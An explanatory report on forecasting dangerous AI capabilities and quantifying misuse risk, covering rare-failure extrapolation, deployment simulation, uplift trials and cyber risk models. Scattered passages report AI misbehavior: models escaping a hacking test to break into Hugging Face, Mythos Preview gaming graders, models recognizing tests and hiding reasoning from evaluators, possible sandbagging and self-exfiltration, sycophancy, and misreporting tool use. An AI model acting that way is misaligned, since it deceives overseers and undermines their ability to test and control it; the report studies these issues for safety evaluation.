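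Claude Mythos Preview is a useful recent case for estimating dangerous skills. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity tests and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits known software weaknesses. It's less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding new ones.

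Anthropic tracks its models on an index that combines hundreds of tests. Progress in the period before Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the change in the trend's slope. The range is wide partly because few tests are hard enough to measure such a capable model. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a statement by Anthropic that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic released later, was one point above the same trend.

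In 2026 a developer can often predict an ordinary test score to within a few points for a model several times larger than those it has already trained, but the date on which a dangerous skill will arrive is uncertain by many months. The upper end of Epoch's interval suggests that a developer should have its safeguards ready about a year before the date on the trend line.

### Harm that comes before release

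METR argues that testing a powerful AI model just before release is too late for some risks. Cars and toys are tested before sale because the danger begins when customers use them, but a powerful AI model can cause harm before release. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and employees can misuse a model that the public has never heard of. A model with goals its developer did not intend could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company during training or internal use.

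METR adds that training is harder to reverse than internal use or release through a company's servers. The company can switch off access, but the weights remain and could still be stolen. METR compares AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before anyone uses the results. It still considers testing before release necessary. It asks developers to forecast abilities before training, to avoid building models their safeguards can't handle, and at a minimum to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

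Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Before measuring a model's hacking ability, a developer therefore needs a rough estimate of it to judge whether the test environment is secure enough.

Later versions of a model need testing even if an early version has been tested. Some of the first comparisons of Mythos Preview used an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. The version that Anthropic gave to outside organizations in April had the same name but was much stronger, so anyone relying on the early results would have underestimated it.

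### Extrapolating to failures too rare to observe

Once a model exists, evaluators usually test it by sending it queries and counting the bad answers. Suppose it fails dangerously on one query in 10 million. A test of 100,000 queries then has a 99 percent chance of finding no failures. If users later send a billion queries, the expected number of failures is 100. By the rule of three, the clean test shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, a rate that would allow up to 30,000 failures in those billion queries.

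In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, found a way to get more information from the same queries. A normal test records one answer per query and marks it good or bad. But a model's output is partly random, so a query it refuses once may produce the bad behavior on the five-hundredth attempt. The researchers therefore measure the probability that a given query produces the behavior, which they call its elicitation probability. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. For a broader behavior, they have to ask the same question many times and count how often the behavior occurs.

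The next step is to rank the queries. Most of the danger usually comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will contain worse ones. Extreme value theory describes how the worst cases should grow with the size of the set. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then far enough into the tail

−ln p(n) = K / n^d

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants K and d by fitting a straight line to ln n and −ln(−ln p) for the ten highest values in the test. They then extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release.

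In an invented example, a tester sends 1,000 queries. The worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 0.005 percent, and the worst in 1,000 has one of about 0.03 percent. The quantity −ln p falls from 10 to 8, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.8.

| One query in | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
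| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.17% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 billion | 2.1 | 12% | Forecast |

The model would almost certainly pass the ordinary test, since even the worst query in it causes a failure only about once in 3,000 attempts. But the worst of a billion queries is forecast to cause a failure about one time in eight.

From the same curve, Jones and colleagues calculate how many queries will exceed a chosen level, such as 50 percent, and the chance of at least one bad answer if users send each query once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, that chance is

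1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

It can be high even if no single query is very effective. With 100,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, it is 63 percent.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have missed by far more. When they used 900 queries to predict results for 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

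A simpler method fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities rather than just the highest. It underestimated the worst query 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which isn't quite what a safety team wants to know. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked whether they contained a key ingredient. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

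The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries after release. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, so they may find something far worse than anything in the test. The method also assumes that the test has already reached the tail. The line has only ten points, so one odd query can shift the forecast a lot. Nobody has checked the forecasts at the scale of a large chatbot. The experiments extended them by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires a factor of a million.

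The elicitation probabilities in a small test can reveal the failure that happens once in 10 million queries if many ordinary queries each have a tiny chance of causing it. But if one odd phrase in 10 million always triggers the failure, and similar phrases do nothing, a test without that phrase gives no sign of it.

### Predicted and actual failure rates at OpenAI

OpenAI has published a more detailed comparison of predicted and actual failure rates than any other developer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, delete the last answer and have the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counts how many of the new answers contain each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool.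 After release, the same grader repeats the count on real conversations with the new model.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes forecasts that OpenAI registered for GPT-5.4 before the model's release in March 2026. The team revised these forecasts after release, when it had improved the simulation, but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It also made forecasts for earlier models after the fact. OpenAI reported a median error of a factor of 1.5, so when the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000 answers, the actual rate was typically about 7 or 15.

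Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2, which is 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

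A simple baseline forecast assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Overall, the simulation did not beat this baseline, coming closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, about what chance would produce. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, it came closer for eight. OpenAI emphasizes this group because large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. That is reasonable, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. The simulation did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the usual tests.

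The same grader produces both the forecast and the result, so any misbehavior it misses is absent from both. The two figures can therefore agree even when the grader is wrong, and their agreement shows only that the simulation was realistic.

OpenAI says the method can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest measuring rarer failures by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. For example, if risky conversations were 100 times as common in the sample as in real use, each failure found in them would count as one hundredth of a failure.

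Simulating agents is harder because they change files and call other services as they work. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had a copy of the original files and examples of past responses, an AI judge could no longer tell simulated work from real work.

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which still lets an outsider check whether a developer's claimed rate is roughly right.

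### Measuring uplift with a trial

A failure rate describes the model's answers. To estimate the risk of misuse, an analyst also needs the model's uplift, which is the difference those answers make to what people can do. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial, in which researchers give all participants the same task, randomly assign each to work with or without the model, and compare the results. Because the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance, a large difference in results is probably due to the model.

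The comparison group has to have whatever a real attacker would use without the model, usually the internet. The measured outcome has to be close to the harm. A written plan for growing a virus is easier to grade than laboratory work, but many people who can write a good plan would fail to carry it out in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with little experience attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. Of the 77 who could use AI models, four completed the core series of tasks (5.2 percent). Of the 76 who had only the internet, five did (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, particularly growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the internet group. None of these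 differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial uplift. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference in completing the core series runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and 6 points would nearly double the internet group's rate. The result is also specific to novices using models from mid-2025. By the time such a trial is published, developers have usually released stronger models.

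Surveys are faster but much less reliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic investigated early reports that the model had made major research contributions by itself and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought. Survey results can help analysts choose what to test in a trial, but they are impressions, and an estimate of expected losses that used them directly would be unreliable.

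### What tests can miss

A test of a dangerous ability gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because a model that fails may have had too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools. Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main ideas in the human solution. Anthropic treats this result as a lower bound because the testers had time for only a limited number of experiments. Simple errors can also hide ability. Anthropic had to rerun tests of Claude Opus 4.6 after finding that a bug in its test software had limited the model to a fifth of the text it could take in at once.

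Scores can also be too high. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained a forecasting program on it. In another, it moved its calculations outside the part of the program the test timed. Anthropic checks for such tricks and excluded those runs, but a tester who missed the tricks would have overestimated the model's skill at the task.

A model may also recognize that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled between 98.9 and 100 percent of the records from six sets of conventional tests as tests, usually because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. A model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. But in a set of tests for scheming,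 GPT-5.2 mentioned 27 percent of the time in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.02 percent in real use.

The problem has grown since then. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, mentioned much more often than its predecessor that it was being evaluated. It also writes out less of its reasoning, so it may often notice a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, an outside group with early access to the model, concluded that its own tests were therefore of limited use. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its safety report on Astra and now monitors the model for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers have it use tools.

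Even realistic tests can miss a fault if nobody checks for it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy" (May 2025), the company explained that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training that had limited flattery.

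The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on its test and trial results and released the update. The user trial was realistic, but it could not have caught the sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Replaying old conversations would probably have produced the same flattering answers, but OpenAI would still have needed a grader that counted them as failures.

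## Turning test results into expected harm

Scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and failure rates are only inputs to a risk model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a 1 percent failure rate means something very different for a rare kind of request than for a common one. To get from a score to a yearly loss, an analyst also has to estimate who would use the ability, how often, and against what defenses.

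SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published a detailed method for building such models. Murray and colleagues describe six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the baseline, pick key risk indicators, estimate what each indicator implies for each factor, and combine the results by simulation. They want to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, the expected damage very probably exceeds $1 billion a year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried the method on cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

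### Choosing the scenarios

Murray and colleagues describe an attack scenario by its attacker, target and method. Attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states. Standard categories give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the team dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets, and favored attacks with a long record. The team also looked for scenarios in which AI could make attackers more skilled or let them attack more often. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, it chose nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

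This procedure can miss important scenarios because it favors familiar attacks, while AI may help new attackers reach new targets in new ways. Murray and colleagues reply that novel attacks probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months, the period their models cover. That is plausible for the number of attacks, but one novel attack could do more damage than thousands of familiar ones. The method also can't account for an attack that nobody has tried, because the baseline number of attempts is zero and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero.

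*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic search. Probabilistic risk assessment, developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries, means tracing possible accidents step by step and estimating how likely each step is. In the paper's version, the assessor works through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor reasons forward from each item to possible harms, and backward from harms to what would make them possible. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming. A longer list makes the assessor less likely to overlook something, but someone still has to put numbers on every scenario that remains.

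### Breaking a scenario into factors

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimate four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They separate the first two to see whether AI brings in new attackers or lets existing ones work faster.

Take an invented scenario with 100 attackers who each make five attempts a year. If 2 percent of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, then

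expected harm = 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $10 million a year

The chance of success usually depends on several stages, and engineers use two standard diagrams to break it down. An event tree starts with an initial event and branches forward wherever something can go right or wrong. Haugen and Rausand's gas leak, in which the shutdown fails but the fire system works, is one path through an event tree. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. A 1975 study of American nuclear reactors was the first to use both on a large scale.

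In the invented scenario, an attacker can get in by either of two routes, which work 12 percent and 9 percent of the time, and must then get past internal defenses, which works 10 percent of the time. If the attacker tries both routes and they succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.88 × 0.91, or about 20 percent. The chance of overall success is then 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 percent. If trying one route rules out the other, the overall chance drops to about 1 percent.

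Analysts must judge how finely to divide the chain. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But each division leaves out some routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the stage as a whole. Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could really happen. For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues used a public catalog that sorts attackers' actions into 14 kinds of objective, and asked for one probability per objective. This kept the models small, but for each probability, experts had to account mentally for every time an attacker might repeat that step.

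### Setting the baseline

Murray and colleagues took the baseline from law-enforcement figures, security companies' reports and past cases, mostly from the two or three years before the study. Like incident counts, these sources miss the many attacks that go unreported, and they give widely different values for the same quantity.

A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model. To test the reviews, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can spot large errors, though only one reviewer was tested, once. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who starts from finished numbers may stay too close to them.

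Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect baselines to become harder to set, because records of attacks without AI will run out as attackers use AI routinely and in ways outsiders can't see. Analysts might then have to rely on uplift trials. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, summarizes a workshop of 22 experts and the analysis that followed.

### Picking indicators

A key risk indicator stands in for something nobody can observe directly, such as how often criminals would succeed with a model that is not yet on sale. Murray and colleagues considered four kinds of evidence: benchmarks, attempts by experts to provoke harmful behavior, uplift trials and incident reports. They chose benchmarks, which are cheap to run and apply to any model. Trials and expert testing are more informative, but they are expensive and their results soon become outdated. There were too few incident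 reports involving AI to use as a basis for the indicator.

For the cyber study, the team looked at about two dozen benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and described a model's ability by the hardest task it could reliably solve. This is an approximation, since models don't all master the tasks in the same order.

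A benchmark may measure the wrong skill. Neither of these benchmarks tests persuasion, for example, although phishing depends on it. Murray and colleagues accept this criticism. Their remedy is to divide factors until each fits one benchmark, and to ask experts what else a model could probably do if it could solve a given task. Dividing the factors works only if suitable benchmarks exist, and the experts must still use their judgment about skills the benchmarks don't measure. Murray and colleagues hope to combine several benchmarks into one measure of ability in later work.

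Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, go further and consider benchmarks most useful for showing that an ability exists, but insufficient for estimating how likely or damaging its use would be. Workshop participants broadly agreed that evaluators should build benchmarks for particular risk scenarios. They also saw promise in more open-ended tests, such as the simulated computer networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses.

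### Asking experts what a score means

No data connect benchmark scores with the number of successful attacks, so Murray and colleagues ask experts. They typically ask how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack, if a given task were the hardest the model could solve. The experts answer for about five levels of model ability, and the analyst fills in the values between them.

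The procedure is called IDEA, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts first answer alone, then compare their reasons in a discussion, and then answer again. The organizers combine the second answers. The discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and missing facts, not to force agreement.

Each answer has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. For the damage from one attack in the invented scenario, an expert might answer $400,000, $4 million, $1.2 million and 90 percent. People asked directly for a 90 percent range tend to give one that is too narrow. Having them choose the limits before stating their confidence is supposed to reduce this overconfidence.

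The process is slow. For one scenario in the cyber study, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of ability and explain their estimates, in two rounds. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. To cover more scenarios, the team also tried simulating experts with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five invented professional profiles, such as someone who leads practice attacks on large companies, and asked it to answer as each one.

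### Combining the factors

Suppose the experts' best guesses for the invented scenario are these:

| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 | × 1.3 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 | × 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | × 1.2 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $28 million | × 2.8 |

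No single factor rises by more than 50 percent, but together they nearly triple the total. An evaluator who tested only whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would find a 50 percent increase and miss most of the uplift. Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the increases to measure how much each factor contributes. Here the chance of success accounts for 39 percent of the rise, the number of attackers for 25 percent, and the other two factors for 18 percent each.

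A single total of $28 million doesn't show how unsure the experts are. Monte Carlo sampling shows this uncertainty by repeating the calculation thousands of times. Each time, a computer draws a value for each uncertain factor, with likelier values drawn more often, and multiplies the factors together. The results form a distribution of possible totals.

The computer needs a curve to draw from. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, a smooth hump between a lowest and a highest value. Its mean is

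(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Now replace the $1.2 million in the invented scenario with the expert's range, treating $400,000 and $4 million as firm limits to keep the arithmetic short. The mean damage per attack is then about $1.53 million. With 23.4 successful attacks a year, the results spread out like this:

| Result | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| 5 percent of draws fall below | $15 million |
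| Median | $34 million |
| Mean | $36 million |
| 5 percent of draws exceed | $63 million |

The mean is higher than $28 million because the range extends much further above the best guess than below it. Giving the chance of success a range of 1 to 10 percent as well, with the same best guess of 3 percent, raises the mean to about $46 million. Multiplying best guesses therefore underestimates expected harm when the ranges are skewed this way, as ranges for damage often are.

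About 18 percent of the draws in the table's simulation exceed $50 million, so given what the expert believes, there is about an 18 percent chance that the *average* yearly loss is above $50 million. The chance of losing that much in a particular year is different because it also depends on luck. Murray and colleagues simulate only uncertainty about the averages, which they warn probably underestimates risks dominated by a few enormous losses. They recommend modeling those risks separately.

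### When the factors depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of events that share a cause can give a badly wrong result. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and get past each of two defenses 30 percent of the time, while the rest get past each only 2 percent of the time. The average for each defense is 16 percent, and multiplying the two averages gives a 2.6 percent chance of getting past both. The actual rate is 4.5 percent, because attackers who pass the first defense are mostly skilled.

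Murray and colleagues avoid this error by asking how likely each step is *if the previous one has succeeded*. In the example, the right answer for the second defense is 28 percent, so the result is 16 percent of 28 percent, or 4.5 percent. The method works as long as experts actually answer the conditional question, which is harder than it sounds.

The team tracks such links by drawing each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every node is an uncertain quantity and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a set of probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. In the cyber models, a benchmark score is a node with arrows to the factors it affects, so entering a new score updates the estimates for all of them. An analyst can also add attackers' skill as a shared cause of several steps.

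The networks also leave out other links, such as the one between the number of attackers and their chance of success. More people would probably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often, but the models treat the two as independent once the benchmark score is known. In the invented scenario, suppose that with AI there are equally likely to be 60 or 200 attackers, and their chance of success is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent. The averages are still 130 attackers and 3 percent, and if the two are independent, expected harm is still $28 million. If they are high together and low together, expected harm is $38 million, and the chance of the worst combination, which costs $72 million a year, rises from one in four to one in two.

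Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume the factors are independent and that this is rarely justified. The number of possible links also grows quickly, from ten pairs among five factors to 45 among ten. Murray and colleagues reply that conditioning on earlier steps and on the benchmark score already captures part of the dependence, and that they left out more elaborate corrections to keep the model simple. They do keep each expert's answers together in the simulation, without mixing in other experts' answers, so someone who is pessimistic about every factor produces a high total.

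If evaluators test a model badly, or if the model deliberately underperforms, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will the estimates for every scenario based on them. Murray and colleagues assume in their published risk models that the tests are accurate, but they expect this possibility to influence the result more than any other factor once it is modeled.

Jackson and co-authors have also proposed a different kind of Bayesian network, which represents the whole system of attackers, abilities and defenses instead of one attack at a time. It handles interactions better, but its probability tables become unmanageable. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts have little data for any of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

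### Results of the cyber study

Murray and colleagues ran their nine models in October 2025. They compared the baseline with the best AI of the time, which solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks and 12.5 percent of BountyBench, and with a hypothetical AI that had mastered both benchmarks. The best AI raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. The hypothetical AI raised it considerably further. No single factor explained the uplift across scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

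Human experts estimated uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. The other eight rely on simulated experts. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each half the human ones, the total would be one eighth of the human total. In the study, the humans' estimates of total uplift were far higher than the simulated ones, in places by more than a factor of ten.

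This doesn't show that the humans were right. They disagreed widely about quantities, especially on harder tasks. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability. With only nine people, such mistakes can shift the result.

In the models of two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI reduced the expected harm. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found another cause in the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. This lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the invented scenario, replacing the upward-leaning range for damage with a symmetric one around $1.2 million would cut the expected harm from $36 million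 to $28 million, with no change in what attackers can do. The same effect could have hidden some uplift in the other scenarios.

All nine models make two simplifying assumptions. The first is that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, because determined users could still get around safeguards. The second is that defenders don't respond, which is doubtful for a yearly estimate, since companies that lose heavily to one kind of attack usually spend more on preventing it.

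Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help defenders and evaluators set priorities by showing which scenarios and factors change most. Comparisons between scenarios also need some caution, because they depend on the same simulated experts. The disagreement is probably the firmest result. It shows that estimates of attackers, attempts and damage need better evidence more urgently than estimates of success rates.

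### A simpler model of computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the research organization GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) use a much simpler model to assess a narrower risk, that of worms that destroy or lock data. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself from computer to computer. They estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively, and that worse versions could have done about $100 billion.

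They divide potential attackers into five classes and estimate two probabilities for each: that the class could launch such a worm within a year, and that at least one member would want to. The product, pᵢ, is the chance of an attack from class i. The expected damage from the first attack in the year is

[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

For example, if the chance of any attack is 20 percent and an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected harm is $2 billion. Halstead and Righetti count only the first attack because it could either prompt better defenses or inspire imitators, and they saw no good way to model which would happen.

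The model has few factors by design. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that simple forecasting models usually do as well as complicated ones when data are sparse. Extra factors also tend to be correlated, and they give the analyst more choices that outsiders can't easily check. One drawback of the simplicity is that the willingness factor combines the number of attackers with how aggressive each one is. Halstead and Righetti say in retrospect that it might have been better to separate the two.

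They replace benchmark scores with one hypothetical test result, a study finding that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working full-time for three months, to build the unusually powerful attack tools that such worms need. They consider getting these tools the main obstacle to a new worm, since the two 2017 attacks came soon after someone leaked such tools from the US National Security Agency. Given that result, and assuming that anyone can download the AI without safeguards, the model's estimate of the added damage is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

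Halstead and Righetti also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) for the final answer directly, in case the model was wrong. The median answers for 2026 were:

| Estimate for 2026 | Group | Without further AI progress | With the hypothetical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | Experts | about 12% | 41% |
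| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

All these answers imply that the AI would multiply the risk by about three to five. The dollar amounts are less convincing. WannaCry and NotPetya together did about $11 billion of damage, or roughly $1 billion a year over a decade, far below $10 billion or $15 billion. Halstead and Righetti themselves find the baseline totals in the last two rows implausible. The totals may be so high partly because few people can tell a 0.1 percent chance from a 0.02 percent one. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 percent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which by itself adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage.

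The agreement between the model and the direct answers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same small group supplied both the direct answers and many of the model's inputs. The group had at most 21 people per round, only eight of them cybersecurity experts, and all of them had read a summary of the study beforehand. They also disagreed sharply about which attackers the danger would come from, so they reached similar totals partly for different reasons. Halstead and Righetti treat their figures as guides to the order of magnitude.

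The survey's median respondents expected AI to reach the hypothetical test result around 2030, but that result has since become less remote. In early 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build working attacks from known flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded 181 times with the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti say it is hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of Mythos Preview's class, without safeguards, would already meet their condition.

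Exposure also depends on how the developer releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) accounts for this in a similar formula with a single multiplier, which is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers, less than 1 if access is restricted, and possibly more than 1 if the weights are public. Using one multiplier for all attackers is a rough approximation. Respondents in the worm survey thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, because skilled ones could get around them.

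### Broad bands instead of precise numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in bands that span powers of ten, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Bands may be more honest than exact figures when nobody can justify the difference between 2 percent and 3 percent. The researchers argue that analysts can't derive exact probabilities for new or very rare events, which have little or no history. Standard engineering calculations don't provide exact probabilities either, because they combine the failure rates of a machine's parts, and an AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways that nobody listed.

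The likelihood of a scenario is the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. If an assessor is certain that the capability exists and puts each of the other two chances between 1 and 10 percent, the likelihood is between 0.01 and 1 percent. Each tenfold range makes the result ten times less precise, so multiplying many of them soon gives a useless estimate, which is a good reason to use only three factors.

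Bands can separate a nuisance from a catastrophe, but they are too wide to show moderate changes. In the invented cyber scenario, $10 million and $28 million a year both fall in the $10 million to $100 million band, so the harm could nearly triple without changing the rating. A developer that wants to know whether a safeguard halves the risk needs something closer to SaferAI's method. This comparison can be useful even if the total is uncertain, because an error that changes the estimates with and without the safeguard by the same factor cancels out of their ratio.

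### Harms without a chain of events

Some harms have no starting event, attacker or moment of success. If employers gradually hire fewer beginners because AI does their work, no single decision causes the damage, and the effects depend on how schools, workers and governments respond. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for labor-market disruption or bias. They expect it to extend to biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, because those can also be broken into steps with measurable harm. That seems reasonable for weapons but less certain for manipulation, which may work through many small influences. Loss of control over AI also has no baseline without AI.

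Wisakanto and colleagues account for such harms by tracing effects through society, including how one disruption makes another worse. This can help an assessor notice a slow harm and describe how it might spread. The numbers are still guesses about how whole institutions behave, and benchmark scores can't inform most of them.

Another option is to ask experts for the probability of harm directly, without estimating each step that leads to it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, asked for the probability of each level of severity over the next five years, for each risk. The levels were described in terms of damage to rights, democracy and wellbeing as well as injuries and money. People can answer such a question even about a slow loss of trust in information, for which nobody could draw a useful fault tree. But without the steps, a developer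 can't work out how much a new test result should change the estimate.

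## Judging whether an advance estimate deserves trust

An advance estimate can be wrong because the analyst gave a listed scenario the wrong probability or loss, or because the analyst left a scenario off the list. In the invented refund shop, the analyst might set the failure rate of the payment check three times too low, or forget the $2 million fraud, which accounts for most of the expected harm. Wider error bars help with the first kind of mistake but not the second, because a simulation draws its values only from the scenarios the analyst listed.

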